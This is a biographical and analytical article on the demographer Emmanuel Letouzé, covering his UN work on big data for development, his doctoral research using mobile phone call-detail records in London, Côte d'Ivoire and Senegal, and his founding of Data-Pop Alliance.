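# Emmanuel Letouzé: from development economics and demography to Data-Pop Alliance

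## From public statistics in Hanoi to the UN's 2012 paper on big data

Emmanuel Letouzé (born 1975) is a French development economist and demographer who directs Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit he co-founded in 2013 to apply data and AI to human development. Development economics studies why some countries stay poor and which policies improve incomes, health and schooling there. Demography studies the size and age of populations and how births, deaths and migration change them. Both fields depend on official statistics, which a state's statistical office produces from censuses, surveys and administrative records. In many poor countries those figures are old, rough or missing. Letouzé has spent much of his career on that problem, at first inside the official system and since 2011 through big data for development, which uses digital traces such as call logs, searches and satellite images to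 inform policy in poorer countries.

### Education and early posts

Letouzé studied at Sciences Po in Paris, where he took a first degree in political science and economics, probably in 1999, and a master's in economic demography in October 2000. His faculty page at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, *Emmanuel Letouzé*, dates the first degree to 1997, but his own curriculum vitae (Letouzé 2023) and a CV from about 2015 both list July 1999. For his master's thesis he spent the summer of 2000 in Dakar, studying the living standards of people who had moved there from the countryside.

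From October 2000 to August 2004, Letouzé worked in Hanoi for the French Ministry of Finance's technical assistance agency. His $2.5 million project advised Vietnam's Ministry of Finance and its General Statistics Office on public finance, official statistics and macroeconomic modelling. According to the earlier CV, he helped design and run the statistical part with INSEE, France's national statistics institute, and Paris21, an international partnership that helps poorer countries build their statistical systems. This gave him experience with the production of official statistics about a decade before he wrote about supplementing them with other sources.

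He went to Columbia in 2004 on a Fulbright scholarship, the US government's exchange award, and finished a master's in international affairs there in May 2006. His thesis returned to the subject of migrants in Vietnam, examining how the country's household registration system affects their welfare. The system ties a family's access to public services to the place where it is registered. He has also drawn political cartoons under the pen name "Manu" since the late 1990s, including more than 350 for the front page of the French regional daily *L'Union*.

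Letouzé then held three posts in New York at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. From January 2006 to June 2007 he was a public finance economist in its poverty group and co-wrote two papers on "fiscal space", the room a government has to spend more without endangering its finances. He then worked on economic recovery after wars until December 2008. In the older of his two CVs, he says he co-authored two chapters of UNDP's 2008 report on the subject and did the data analysis for all of it, but in the newer one he calls himself the report's main author. From December 2008 to August 2009 he was on the research team for the 2009 *Human Development Report*, which dealt with migration. He was lead author of the chapter on who moves, where and why, and co-wrote a background paper using a gravity model, which predicts the flow of people between two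 places from their sizes and the distance between them. The accuracy of such a model is limited by the accuracy of the migrant counts it uses.

Most biographies give 2009 as the end of Letouzé's time at UNDP, but his page at ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish AI research institute, gives 2010. The extra year may reflect consulting work. After starting a doctorate at Berkeley in September 2009, he kept writing for UNDP, on governance and climate change in the Arab states and on Ghana's budget, and he edited the French version of the 2010 *Human Development Report*.

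### The "statistical tragedy"

When Letouzé arrived at UNDP, the Millennium Development Goals were halfway through their term. UN member states had set these eight goals for 2015, among them halving extreme poverty and cutting child deaths by two thirds. Judging whether a country had halved its poverty rate required one figure for the start of the period and another for the end. In 2015 he told Anmol Rajpurohit, in *Interview with Emmanuel Letouzé, Data-Pop Alliance, on Big Data and Development*, that one of his first tasks in 2006 had been to review where such numbers came from. He compared the process to sausage-making, in that one would rather not know how it is done. UN agencies gathered figures from national statistical systems and other sources, and did their own calculations on some of them. The UN's figure for an indicator sometimes differed from the country's.

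Letouzé calls the wider lack of reliable statistics a "statistical tragedy". He credits the phrase to Shanta Devarajan, a World Bank economist who wrote in 2011 about the poor data on African economies and populations. Devarajan adapted it from "growth tragedy", economists' term for the decades up to the mid-1990s when income per head in much of Africa stood still or fell. Letouzé also quotes Claire Melamed of the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, who later made the more exact point that many development figures do exist, but most of what people take for facts are estimates that often turn out to have been quite far off.

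The causes he lists are ordinary. Surveys are expensive and need skilled staff. Nobody can run a proper census during a civil war. National offices train young statisticians, who soon get better-paid offers from the UN, a charity or a company.

Population growth makes the errors worse. Historians of sixteenth-century Europe can often treat a population as constant over a short period because growth was close to zero, but this doesn't work for a fast-growing country. A country that counted 10 million people at its last census, ten years ago, would now have about 12.2 million if its population had grown by 2 per cent a year, and about 13.4 million if it had grown by 3 per cent. One percentage point of uncertainty about growth therefore leaves a gap of 1.2 million people and an error of up to a tenth in every figure "per head". Ronald Lee, the Berkeley demographer who supervised Letouzé's doctorate,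 compared the job to trying to hit a moving target. Demographers do have indirect methods, such as estimating child mortality from mothers' reports of how many of their children are still alive. These methods give decent estimates, but too slowly to be much help to a minister who wants to know what a rise in food prices did last month.

### Global Pulse and the idea of real-time data

Because of that delay, the UN Secretary-General's office set up a small unit called UN Global Pulse in 2009, after the financial crisis, to find out whether digital data could show sooner how a shock was hitting poor people. Letouzé joined as senior development economist in January 2011 and stayed a year. He called the paper he wrote there his first foray into what was then a tiny field.

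Global Pulse published the paper, *Big Data for Development: Challenges and Opportunities*, in May 2012. It names Letouzé as the author and also lists editors and research support. It is slightly unclear when he wrote it. In the same interview, he told Rajpurohit both that the work dated from 2010–11 and that he had written it in 2011. The 2011 date fits his CVs better, since he had not yet joined Global Pulse in 2010.

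The UN paper's central term is "real-time" data, which Letouzé defined in two parts. Patrick Meier, a specialist in mapping crises from digital reports, quoted the definition in full in his blog review, iRevolutions' *Big Data for Development* (2012). Real-time information becomes available within a short and relevant period, and it arrives in time for someone to act on it, so that action and data form a feedback loop. The definition sets no fixed number of seconds or days. A weekly food price index is real-time for a ministry that revises its subsidies every month, while a daily damage report comes too late for a team digging people out of rubble. Whether data are real-time also depends partly on the user, because data that nobody analyses or acts on in time do not count, however fast they arrive.

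Letouzé focused mainly on "data exhaust", the traces people unintentionally leave when they use digital services to make phone calls, buy things, search the web or transfer mobile money. The best-known kind is phone companies' call-detail records, which later became the subject of his doctorate. He also included what people publish online, readings from physical sensors such as satellites, and reports that citizens deliberately submit.

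He expected these sources to contain "digital smoke signals". A household that loses income changes its behaviour well before a survey team visits. It may buy phone credit in smaller amounts, search for work, draw down its mobile savings or complain online about the price of rice. Thousands of such changes in the same district in the same week might be a sign of distress, even though one alone means nothing.

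He drew three uses from this. The first is early warning, where an unusual pattern prompts a faster response to a crisis. The second is real-time awareness, a current and detailed picture of how people are living that helps officials design and target programmes. The third is real-time feedback, which lets officials see that a policy is failing in time to correct it.

Global Pulse had run trials with data companies and research institutions, and UN News' *Use of ‘Big Data’ in development highlighted at UN Headquarters meeting* lists the results that officials presented at the paper's formal launch in July 2012. Talk on social media gave early signs of jumps in unemployment in the United States and Ireland. Food prices collected from websites closely matched the official consumer price index in six Latin American countries. In Indonesia, tweets about the price of rice moved with official food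 price inflation. The paper also includes a retrospective study of the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti, which found that Twitter and online news could have shown health officials the spread of the disease two weeks sooner.

These results are encouraging, but nearly all of them came from comparing a digital series with an official one and finding that the two moved together. This shows that digital data can be faster, but not that they work where no official figure exists to check them against, which is the situation the "statistical tragedy" describes. The unemployment trial came from two rich countries with good labour statistics and heavy use of social media. On this evidence, digital data could fill in the months between official releases, but it was much less clear that they could replace official statistics where none existed.

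### The difficulties Letouzé saw

Letouzé devoted much of the paper to what could go wrong. He called privacy the most sensitive issue and, following the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, defined it as people's right to control or influence what others may disclose about them. He wanted strict rules, backed by technical tools, in place before anyone analysed such data at scale. Access was a more practical obstacle, because the most informative data exhaust sits with phone companies, banks and web firms, which have commercial and legal reasons not to share it.

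Another problem is sample bias, the error that arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from the population it is meant to describe. Phone users in a poor country tend to be richer, more urban and more often male than their neighbours. Letouzé answered that phone data at least represent phone users, quickly and in large numbers, and that the gap between them and everyone else would narrow as phones spread. The first point is true but of limited use to policymakers, because the people without phones are often the ones an anti-poverty programme is meant to reach. The second is a forecast, and it overlooks how differently two phone owners may use their phones, which means bias can persist long after nearly everyone has one.

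He was more persuasive in answering the objection that opinions and rumours on social media may be false. He argued that a false belief can be exactly what one needs to track, since a mistaken fear of food shortages can empty the shops as fast as a real shortage.

Large datasets also produce false patterns. Suppose an analyst compares the unemployment rate with 1,000 unrelated search terms and accepts any match that would arise by chance only one time in twenty. About 50 terms will pass, and the analyst won't be able to tell that these matches are due to chance without testing them on new data.

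Detecting anomalies, which early warning depends on, is harder still. The analyst has to know what is normal before calling anything abnormal, and real crises are rare. Suppose a system monitors 500 districts, five of which are in trouble. It catches four of the five and raises false alarms in only 5 per cent of the others, or about 25 districts. Officials receive 29 alarms, of which four are real. Letouzé did not think any general rule could determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what one is monitoring and why. Meier's review describes a case in which the risk of false alarms was clearly acceptable. After tornadoes in 2011, Craig Fugate, then head of the US federal disaster agency, sent relief supplies based on social media reports, without waiting for a damage assessment. He reasoned that if half the trucks came back full, that was a smaller loss than a day's delay.

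### The text messages from Haiti

Letouzé's example of a false pattern drew the sharpest criticism of the paper. On 12 January 2010 an earthquake destroyed much of Port-au-Prince. Within four days Haitians could text their location and needs to a free number, and volunteers translated the messages and plotted them on an online map using Ushahidi, a crisis-mapping platform. The later argument was over whether the messages, taken together, showed where the damage was; nobody disputed that this work helped rescuers find people.

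*Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs* (Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann, 2012), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the locations of 1,645 messages with those of some 33,800 damaged buildings and found that the two patterns were correlated. Experts had needed two months to map the damage from aerial photographs, while the messages were mapped almost at once. Meier, who was working with Ushahidi, had already publicised the early findings in iRevolutions' *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010) as proof that unrepresentative data could still support serious statistics.

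Three statisticians writing for Benetech, a Californian non-profit that builds technology for human rights work, disagreed. In *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*, Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) reported a reanalysis in which Lum rebuilt the dataset as closely as she could, with 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings. Once she added to the model where buildings had stood before the earthquake, the messages provided almost no further information about where the damage was. If anything, more messages went with slightly fewer damaged buildings.

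An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. District A has 1,000 buildings, of which 200 collapse, and people there send 100 texts. District B has 100 buildings, of which 40 collapse, and people there send 10. Texts and collapsed buildings rise together because larger districts have more of both. But a street map from the week before would also have pointed to A, and the texts don't show that B lost twice the share of its buildings. In the real data, most messages were requests for food, water or medical help rather than reports of damage, and Ball and colleagues suggested that people may have left the ruins before they texted.

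Letouzé's paper used the reanalysis to illustrate a spurious correlation. Meier thought the paper should be required reading for anyone in the humanitarian field, but he objected on iRevolutions that this example was unbalanced. The paper cited a blog post that Benetech had never submitted for peer review and left out the Joint Research Centre's peer-reviewed article. Meier held that the original result stood until the counter-findings passed peer review.

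Letouzé replied twice in the comments under the review. He wrote that he had not meant to take sides and had not called Benetech's work "evidence". He agreed that his account was truncated, and said this was because the paper was short and written for a general audience. But he did not accept that an argument loses its value because no journal has reviewed it, and he thought this one mattered well beyond Haiti. A disaster changes who can report it, and the areas with the most deaths may have the fewest people left to send a text.

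Meier's complaint about the omission was fair. The journal article came out on 2 February 2012, just after Letouzé had left Global Pulse but three months before the paper appeared, so there was time to add a sentence. Letouzé had the better case on the substance. Corbane and colleagues had shown that messages and damage were correlated, while Ball and colleagues had asked what the messages added for someone who already had a map of the city. Both results can be true of the same data, but the second question is the useful one for a coordinator deciding where to send teams. Meier acknowledged that he could be wrong and that econometrics was not his strength. The two men were soon working together, and their report on big data and conflict prevention, with Patrick Vinck of Harvard as third author, appeared in April 2013.

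The same dispute led Letouzé to urge the paper's readers to become "sophisticated users of information", a phrase he credited to Jim Fruchterman, Benetech's chief executive. He meant people who know the limits of each source before they base a decision on it.

### Reception

At the July launch, Robert Orr, the UN's assistant secretary-general for policy planning, said the question was no longer whether data science would apply to the UN's work. "It's about how," he said, according to UN News. Global Pulse was by then preparing local "Pulse Labs" with the governments of Indonesia and Uganda, and Australia was paying for the one in Jakarta. Orr was considerably more confident than Letouzé had been in the paper, where he repeatedly argued that whether data were good enough depended on their intended use.

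Letouzé said the paper opened doors for him. During 2013 he advised Paris21, his partner from the Hanoi years, on what the new data sources meant for statistical offices. That work led to *Official Statistics, Big Data, and Human Development* (2015), which he wrote with Jütting, Paris21's manager. By then he had begun to doubt that a lack of data was the main reason poor countries stayed poor.

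## His Berkeley doctorate on what phone records reveal about populations

While advising statistical offices on new data sources, Letouzé was testing those sources himself for a doctorate in demography at the University of California, Berkeley. Columbia SIPA lists a Berkeley fellowship from 2010 to 2013, which overlaps with his year at Global Pulse, and another for 2013–14. He returned to his research after leaving the UN in 2012 and finished the degree in 2016.

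In the same years he also continued his older line of work, working on the 2013 and 2014 editions of a report on fragile states, countries whose governments are too weak to provide basic security and services. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published both. The 2013 edition covered the money flowing into fragile states, and the 2014 edition covered how their governments raise taxes, a subject close to that of his UNDP papers on fiscal space.

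Letouzé's dissertation, *Applications and Implications of Big Data for Demo-Economic Analysis*, has six chapters. The first covers the rise of Big Data, which he describes through the "3 Cs" of crumbs, capacities and communities. The next four are experiments with phone records. The last covers the politics of Big Data, including consent, fairness and power, and in it he endorses open algorithms as a way to give people more control over the data they generate.

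### What a phone record contains

Phone companies create call-detail records (CDRs) to bill their customers. A record gives the time and duration of a call and the location of the parties, but not what they said. UN Global Pulse's *Mobile Phone Network Data for Development* (2013) compares CDRs to the lines of an itemised phone bill. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (Jacques, 2018) shows a typical record of a call that began at 15:22 on 18 January 2018, lasted 456 seconds and ran from a phone near mast 12 to one near mast 365.

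For a demographer, the mast is the valuable part of a phone record. A phone that connects to the same mast on most nights probably belongs to someone who lives nearby, and if its usual night-time mast changes permanently, the owner has probably moved. A census records where people live about every ten years, and much less often in some countries. Phone records could show where people are this week, including seasonal workers who leave and come back between censuses.

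The records have large gaps, though. A phone appears in them only when someone uses it, and the company usually stores only the mast where the call began. That locates the phone to within a few hundred metres to a few kilometres in a city, and much less precisely in the countryside. It's also hard to count people from SIM cards, because a whole family could share one phone and a trader with two SIM cards would count twice. Jacques quotes figures for Senegal in 2009, when there were 57 subscriptions per 100 people but 87 per cent of households had a phone, and the average household had nine members.

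Researchers can't normally get such records. Letouzé's came from competitions in which phone companies released anonymised data. For the first Data for Development challenge, the French operator Orange provided records from five million customers in Côte d'Ivoire, covering December 2011 to April 2012 (Blondel, Esch and colleagues, 2012). Orange's second challenge covered Senegal in 2013.

### Crime hotspots in London

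The London experiment grew out of a similar competition, which the Spanish phone company Telefónica helped organise in September 2013. Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues published a first version, *Once Upon a Crime* (2014), without Letouzé. He joined them for the journal version, *Moves on the street* (2015), which reports the same accuracy of almost 70 per cent.

Telefónica had divided London into 124,119 small areas. For every hour of three weeks in December 2012 and early January 2013, it estimated how many people were in each area, their sex and age group, and whether they lived there, worked there or were visiting. The company had scaled these figures up from its own customers' calls. The researchers added 68 official statistics, such as house prices and unemployment, and police data on reported crimes. They labelled an area a hotspot if it had more reported crimes in January 2013 than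 the median of five.

They then trained a random forest on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. This model combines many decision trees, each of which classifies an area through a series of yes-or-no questions, and uses the most common result. Always guessing "hotspot" would have been right in 53.2 per cent of cases. The model was right in 62.2 per cent with a rich set of official statistics alone, 68.4 per cent with three weeks of phone data alone, and 69.5 per cent with both. The most useful predictors were how much the share of people at home varied from day to day and how mixed the people in an area were.

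This result is weaker as a forecast than it sounds. The test areas came from the same city and month as the training areas, and the phone data ran into the first five days of January, so the model was estimating crime in areas left out of training more than predicting future crime. More than half of the areas counted as hotspots, so the classification wouldn't help a police chief much in deciding where to send patrols.

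Bogomolov and colleagues also had the crime data for December, but they did not report how accurate it would have been to assume that January's hotspots would match December's. Ball, Klingner and Lum had raised a similar objection to the use of text messages from Haiti, where a map from before the earthquake served the same purpose. Bogomolov and colleagues argued that their method can flag places where people seldom report crimes, because those places resemble known hotspots. But the model learned from reported crimes, so it probably misses such places too.

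Letouzé returned to the subject with Marco De Nadai and others in a 2020 study of several cities. According to *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of the field, they found that models combining data on residents, places and movement performed better.

### Rain, movement and conflict in Côte d'Ivoire

In the next chapter, Letouzé used phone records to check an assumption that other economists rely on when they study whether poverty causes civil war. They can't answer that question by comparing poor and rich countries, because wars also destroy economies and bad government may cause both poverty and war. One solution is an instrument, a third variable that shifts the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Rainfall looks ideal in farming countries, since drought lowers incomes and war doesn't cause drought. If conflict becomes more common after dry years,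 the lost income must be responsible, provided that rain affects conflict only through the economy. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction.

In an invented example, a dry year cuts incomes by 10 per cent and raises the risk of conflict by 4 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.4 points of extra risk for each per cent of lost income. But if 1 of the 4 points arises because armed groups can travel more easily on dry roads, the true effect of income is 0.3 points, and the economist has overstated it by a third.

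Letouzé combined the Ivorian phone records with weather data and found a statistically significant relationship between the weather and people's movements. He concluded that weather could affect conflict by routes other than the economy, which casts doubt on rainfall as an instrument in settings like this one.

I would be wrong to call this a refutation of the earlier research.

The phone records are evidence that weather changes how people move, but not that this movement leads to conflict. Some movement also results from lost income, so it doesn't break the exclusion restriction. For example, Orange's *Leveraging mobile phone data to understand temporary migration in Senegal* describes how farming families send members away to work when the rains fail. The Ivorian records also cover only five months, mostly in the dry season, whereas conflict researchers usually use rainfall over a whole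 year.

The economist Heather Sarsons had raised a similar doubt using Indian data. Incomes depend less on rain in districts where dams irrigate the fields, yet she found that rainfall still predicted riots there. According to a post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog, she had ruled out migration as the reason, but calm or unrest may spread from nearby districts without dams, and the previous year's rainfall might still be a valid instrument. Her result on migration doesn't contradict Letouzé's, because bad weather can prevent short trips without making anyone move house.

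### Estimating poverty

Letouzé used the same Ivorian records to estimate poverty. He measured it with a multidimensional poverty index, which counts the ways a household is deprived, for example in health, schooling and housing. He based the index on the Demographic and Health Survey, a household survey that many poorer countries have run. To make such estimates, researchers usually describe each area by how its residents use their phones, find the combination of habits that best matches poverty in the survey, and then apply that formula to places or months without a survey.

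He called the results promising. In a related study, Letouzé, Prydz and colleagues set out to estimate poverty and population for the country's 11 regions and its 255 sub-districts. The sub-district estimates are more useful to a government but harder to check, because household surveys usually have enough respondents for a reliable average in each region but not in each sub-district. Regional estimates are easier to check, but 11 regions are too few for a demanding test. Šćepanović, Mishkovski and colleagues (2015) worked on the same problem. In *Mobile Phone Call Data as a Regional Socio-Economic Proxy Indicator*, they inferred from the timing of calls where Orange's Ivorian customers lived and worked, and compared the patterns with census and poverty figures.

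Letouzé had already identified the main difficulty in a blog post from about 2013, *Could Big Data provide alternative measures of poverty and welfare?*, on the OECD's website. Building such a model takes "ground truth", meaning survey data on people's actual level of poverty, and the countries that most need the model don't have it. They could borrow a formula from a neighbour, but people in the two countries may use their phones differently, so the results would be highly conjectural. He left open whether bad data would then be better than none. Where a good survey exists, he thought phone records could show changes in living standards before the next survey.

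### Counting people in Senegal

In Senegal, Letouzé could measure sample bias directly, because the country held a census in the same year as the phone records. He did this work with Gabriel Pestre of Data-Pop Alliance and Emilio Zagheni, a demographer then at the University of Washington. *Assessing Biases in Call-detail records for Development Estimates* (Pestre, Letouzé and Zagheni, 2016) gave the full analysis, and the *World Bank Economic Review* published the article in 2020 as *The ABCDE of Big Data*.

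By then Letouzé had taken a position on Haiti. He and his co-authors credited Ball, Klingner and Lum with the first detailed account of this kind of bias, and wrote that the text messages had given a misleading picture of the damage. They also cited Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when most tweets about the storm came from Manhattan, although it hit other parts of New York and New Jersey much harder.

They distinguished three sources of bias. Phone users, or one company's customers, may differ from everyone else. The mix of users changes as people join and leave. And the same people may use their phones differently at weekends, on holiday or from one year to the next.

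Another invented example shows how this leads to an undercount. A town and a rural district each have 10,000 people. In the town, 60 per cent of them use the company's phones, and in the rural district 20 per cent do, so the records show 6,000 and 2,000 callers. An analyst who knows only that 40 per cent of people use these phones overall will multiply both numbers by 2.5, which gives 15,000 people in the town and 5,000 in the rural district. The total is right, but the rural estimate is half the true population, and a ministry that relied on it would build half as many clinics there as it should.

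The real data covered 146,352 Orange customers across 123 districts (*arrondissements*) for all of 2013. For comparison, Senegal's statistical office supplied a one-tenth sample of its census. Orange had included only customers who used their phones on more than three quarters of days, and excluded numbers with 1,000 or more calls and texts a week, which were probably machines or shared phones. Pestre and colleagues treated the sample as representative of Orange's subscribers. This is doubtful because the rules exclude occasional callers and some shared phones, and many poor people would appear in the records in one of those two ways.

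They started with the standard model, which other researchers had developed for France and Portugal:

log(population) = α + β × log(callers)

The model accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation between districts, with β at 0.49. β would be 1 if each caller represented the same number of people in every district. With these estimates, a district with 10 callers in the sample has about 12,500 people, or 1,250 per caller, while one with 1,000 callers has about 120,000, or 120 per caller.

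The model also underestimated the population of districts with many young people and overestimated that of districts with older people, as one would expect if children don't have phones. Adding each district's mean age raised the share of variation explained to about 82 per cent. For the same number of callers, each extra year of mean age lowered the population estimate by about 13 per cent. This effect seems too large to come from children alone. Mean age probably also reflects wealth and city life, because Senegal's towns have smaller families and more phones.

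Pestre and colleagues then asked whether a government with only regional figures could use them to estimate each district's population. They fitted the model to the 14 regions, applied it to the 123 districts and compared the results with the census. The average errors they report are percentages of the logarithm of population, which makes them look tiny. The table shows them as numbers of people for a district of 60,000.

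| Model | Fitted to the districts themselves | Fitted to the 14 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Callers only | 2.80% (36% too high or 27% too low) | 7.21% (121% too high or 55% too low) |
| Callers and mean age | 2.52% (32% too high or 24% too low) | 3.53% (47% too high or 32% too low) |

Without age, a typical estimate from regional figures is more than double the true population or less than half of it. Including age reduces the error to between a third and a half, which is still too large for planning schools or vaccinations in a single district. The age correction also requires the mean age in every district, which normally comes from a census.

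### When a constant bias cancels out

Measuring change is easier than measuring totals. Suppose the population of the invented rural district grows from 10,000 to 11,000 while the share of phone users stays at 20 per cent. The number of callers rises from 2,000 to 2,200. The analyst's estimate of the total is still half of what it should be, but the estimated growth rate of 10 per cent is correct because the share is the same in both years and cancels out.

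Comparing two districts can also remove the effect of changes that both share, a method known as difference-in-differences. If a price cut adds 5 per cent to the number of callers everywhere, a district whose population grew by 10 per cent will show a rise of 15.5 per cent, and a neighbour with a stable population will show a rise of 5 per cent. Dividing 1.155 by 1.05 gives 1.10, which matches the true population growth of 10 per cent.

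This stops working when phone use changes in one district but not in the other. If a new mast raises the share of users in the rural district from 20 to 25 per cent, callers go up to 2,500 and the analyst reports population growth of 25 per cent where there was none. It also fails when newcomers differ from residents, since 1,000 farm labourers without phones would not appear in the records. Both problems are likely over several years in a country where phones are spreading quickly and unevenly. They are less serious over a few months, although a festival or holiday season can still change how much people call.

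Pestre and colleagues tried the method on two parts of the capital with similar levels of phone use, Grand Dakar and the commercial centre, Dakar Plateau. The number of callers moved in parallel in the two areas from August to January, but from February to July it rose in the Plateau. After subtracting the change in Grand Dakar, they estimated 941 extra callers, with a standard error of 154, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggested that it came from tourists and from workers who spend the dry months in the city and go home to farm when it rains. The second explanation does not quite fit the timing, because the dry season starts around November, about three months before the rise.

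They put the increase at about 100,000 people, which seems inconsistent with their own model. The standard formula gives about 380,000 residents for some 10,500 callers, and adding another 941 callers raises that by only about 16,000. The formula does give about 117,000 people for a separate district with 941 callers, which may be the source of the 100,000 figure. Nobody counted the Plateau's residents in both halves of the year, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't confirm its result.

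### Surveys and the scientific method

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that scientists with enough data could do without theories. Letouzé concluded in his dissertation that Big Data would not make the scientific method obsolete and that digital data could not replace traditional sources such as surveys. But he expected Big Data to change social science dramatically, and social science to influence Big Data in turn.

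His own experiments support his view of surveys. He needed police reports in London, a household survey in Côte d'Ivoire and a census in Senegal to learn anything from phone records about crime, poverty or population.

The case for the scientific method is that people need explanations as well as patterns. The London model can pick out areas with more crime, but it doesn't explain why crime happens there, which a mayor needs to know to reduce it. In the rainfall chapter, the link between weather and movement mattered only because economists had a theory of how rain leads to conflict and had stated it clearly enough for Letouzé to test one of its assumptions.

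## Founding Data-Pop Alliance with partners at Harvard and MIT

Letouzé began planning an organisation of his own while he was still a doctoral student. He told Rajpurohit in 2015 that the idea dated from late 2012, when his paper for Global Pulse was bringing him invitations to speak and write. He was also going to many hackathons and "data dives", short events where volunteers with technical skills use data to work on a social problem. He doubted that they would make much difference, because he thought the "data-for-good" story overlooked politics. A map of a city's poorest streets, for example, changes nothing if the council already knows where they are and prefers to spend its money elsewhere. Letouzé wanted something more academic that would train people, deal with politics and work with partners in poorer countries, as he had in Vietnam.

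In the summer of 2013, Letouzé put the idea to Patrick Vinck, one of his co-authors on the conflict prevention report. Vinck worked at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative (HHI), a university centre that studies relief in wars and disasters. According to *Patrick Vinck*, a profile from the UN's staff college (UNSSC), he is HHI's director of research and co-founded KoBoToolbox, a data collection service. Vinck agreed at once, although the plan was still vague.

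Letouzé then approached Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a professor at the MIT Media Lab and a leading figure in using digital traces to study behaviour. The two had exchanged a few emails since 2011, and Letouzé was nervous about asking. Pentland said "sure" and became academic director. "With him we were credible," Letouzé recalled. The third partner was the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), where Claire Melamed worked. Her colleague Emma Samman asked the institute's director, then called Letouzé ten minutes later and said the institute would join.

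The Rockefeller Foundation had contacted Letouzé in the autumn of 2013 while surveying the field, and after months of talks it gave $399,625 to start the organisation. The foundation's list of 2014 grants names ODI as the recipient, so the money went through an existing institution. ThoughtWorks, a technology company, provided space in New York. Only Sciences Po, Letouzé's old university, where he later taught, refused even to discuss working together, telling him it did not see the need.

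A friend, Paul Ladd, came up with the name "Data-Pop", which was meant to suggest data, people and an explosion. An advertising company in Los Angeles already had that name and asked the founders to change it, so they added "Alliance". The launch reception took place in New York on 17 November 2014, according to Data-Pop Alliance's *History*.

Biographies give the founding year as 2013 or 2014 because they count from different events. Columbia SIPA and the Alliance's website give 2013, when Letouzé was recruiting his partners. Letouzé (2017) wrote in a set of lecture slides, *Data, Development, and Democracy?*, that the three institutions created the Alliance in 2014. Its first informal meeting with outside supporters, first large grant and launch all took place that year. Letouzé's 2023 CV includes both dates, listing him as co-founder from 2013 and director from January 2014.

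### His posts at Harvard and MIT

Letouzé has held several titles at the two universities, and his biographies use different ones for what seems to be the same connection.

| Institution | Title | Dates | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Humanitarian Initiative | Fellow, visiting fellow, research affiliate, visiting researcher or visiting scientist | From October 2013 at the latest | Affiliation alongside his main job |
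| MIT Media Lab | Visiting scholar | By December 2014, and again in 2019 | Temporary visitor |
| MIT Media Lab, Pentland's Human Dynamics group | Postdoctoral visiting scholar | September 2016 to December 2017 | Temporary research post after the doctorate |
| MIT Connection Science | Founding fellow | From 2014 | Fellowship alongside his main job |

MIT's *Visiting and affiliate appointments* defines a visiting scholar as someone who works there for between a week and a year, and calls such posts "temporary by definition". Letouzé's postdoctoral stay, which he spent on big data for human development, lasted 16 months, so MIT presumably extended it. In *Make Measurement Matter*, his slides for a 2019 conference, Letouzé (2019) again described himself as a visiting scholar at the Media Lab.

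Connection Science is an MIT team that works on data and AI with companies and governments. Its profile of Letouzé, *Emmanuel Letouze*, confirms his title of founding fellow. He kept the title while he was a research fellow in Barcelona, so it did not require him to work at MIT full-time.

ELLIS Alicante gives Letouzé's title at Harvard as "visiting scientist". Under MIT's *Research Affiliate and Visiting Scientist Appointments Request Form* (2020), visiting scientists are on campus and take part in research, whereas research affiliates need not be on campus and have no set research duties. Letouzé's biographies use both titles for his Harvard connection, so they are a poor guide to how much time he spent there.

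None of these was a faculty post. Letouzé's CV lists the postdoctoral stay under education and the two fellowships under appointments, with no Harvard or MIT job under employment. A short 2025 profile from Berlin Science Week mentions the two universities only as partners in founding the Alliance.

### From three Vs to three Cs

In the Alliance's first publications, Letouzé argued for a different definition of Big Data. Around 2010–12, the usual definition was the three Vs of volume, velocity and variety. Letouzé (2015) objected in *Big Data and Development* that the Vs cover only the data and treat the change as one of quantity. He proposed three Cs instead, and capitalized "Big Data" when he meant all three together.

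Crumbs are the data, named after Pentland's phrase "digital breadcrumbs". They are mostly the unintended traces that Letouzé had called "data exhaust" in his UN paper. Capacities are the computers, methods and skills that turn crumbs into information. Communities are the people who produce and use both, from phone companies and data scientists to someone checking an online map before driving to a meeting. Each of the three affects the others. For example, a new method produces new data, the data give someone an idea for a company, and the company then needs people with new skills.

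Whether data is a crumb depends on its origin. Letouzé and Jütting point out that a spreadsheet of daily call totals for 100 phone masts is small but counts as Big Data, while all the censuses ever taken would fill enormous files and do not. Defining Big Data by origin is more useful than the Vs to anyone interpreting the figures, because it draws attention to sample bias, the problem Letouzé met in Senegal. He told Rajpurohit that the third C, community, is potentially the whole world. That is too broad to help anyone decide what Big Data includes, so the third C works better as a reminder to ask who is involved.

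### What this means for a statistical office

If Big Data is only data, a national statistical office has to ask whether phone records or online prices would help it produce figures faster or more cheaply. The head of France's INSEE saw little point, because the new indicators would save only a few days. That is sensible for a country with frequent and reliable statistics. Many offices were interested but had done little. In a non-representative 2013 survey that Paris21 ran for Letouzé and his colleagues, 94 per cent of respondents thought Big Data could supplement official statistics, but fewer than 15 per cent said their institution had used it.

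Letouzé thought the question was too narrow. He compared the people asking it to aristocrats in the industrial revolution who wondered how to use coal without noticing what was happening outside their windows. By his definition, an office also has to deal with the people who hold and analyse the data. If a phone company offered an office monthly population estimates for each district, the office would want to know how accurate they were, but also whether its staff could check the method, whether the company could withdraw the data the next year, and whether the customers had any say.

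Letouzé and Jütting called this kind of engagement a political obligation. In their view, a statistical office exists to give a society knowledge of itself and to give people a place to debate openly what to measure and why. If it doesn't engage, private firms may publish competing figures using methods nobody can check. They warned that within a decade foreigners might produce all the data on African economies from a distance, with little or no local involvement.

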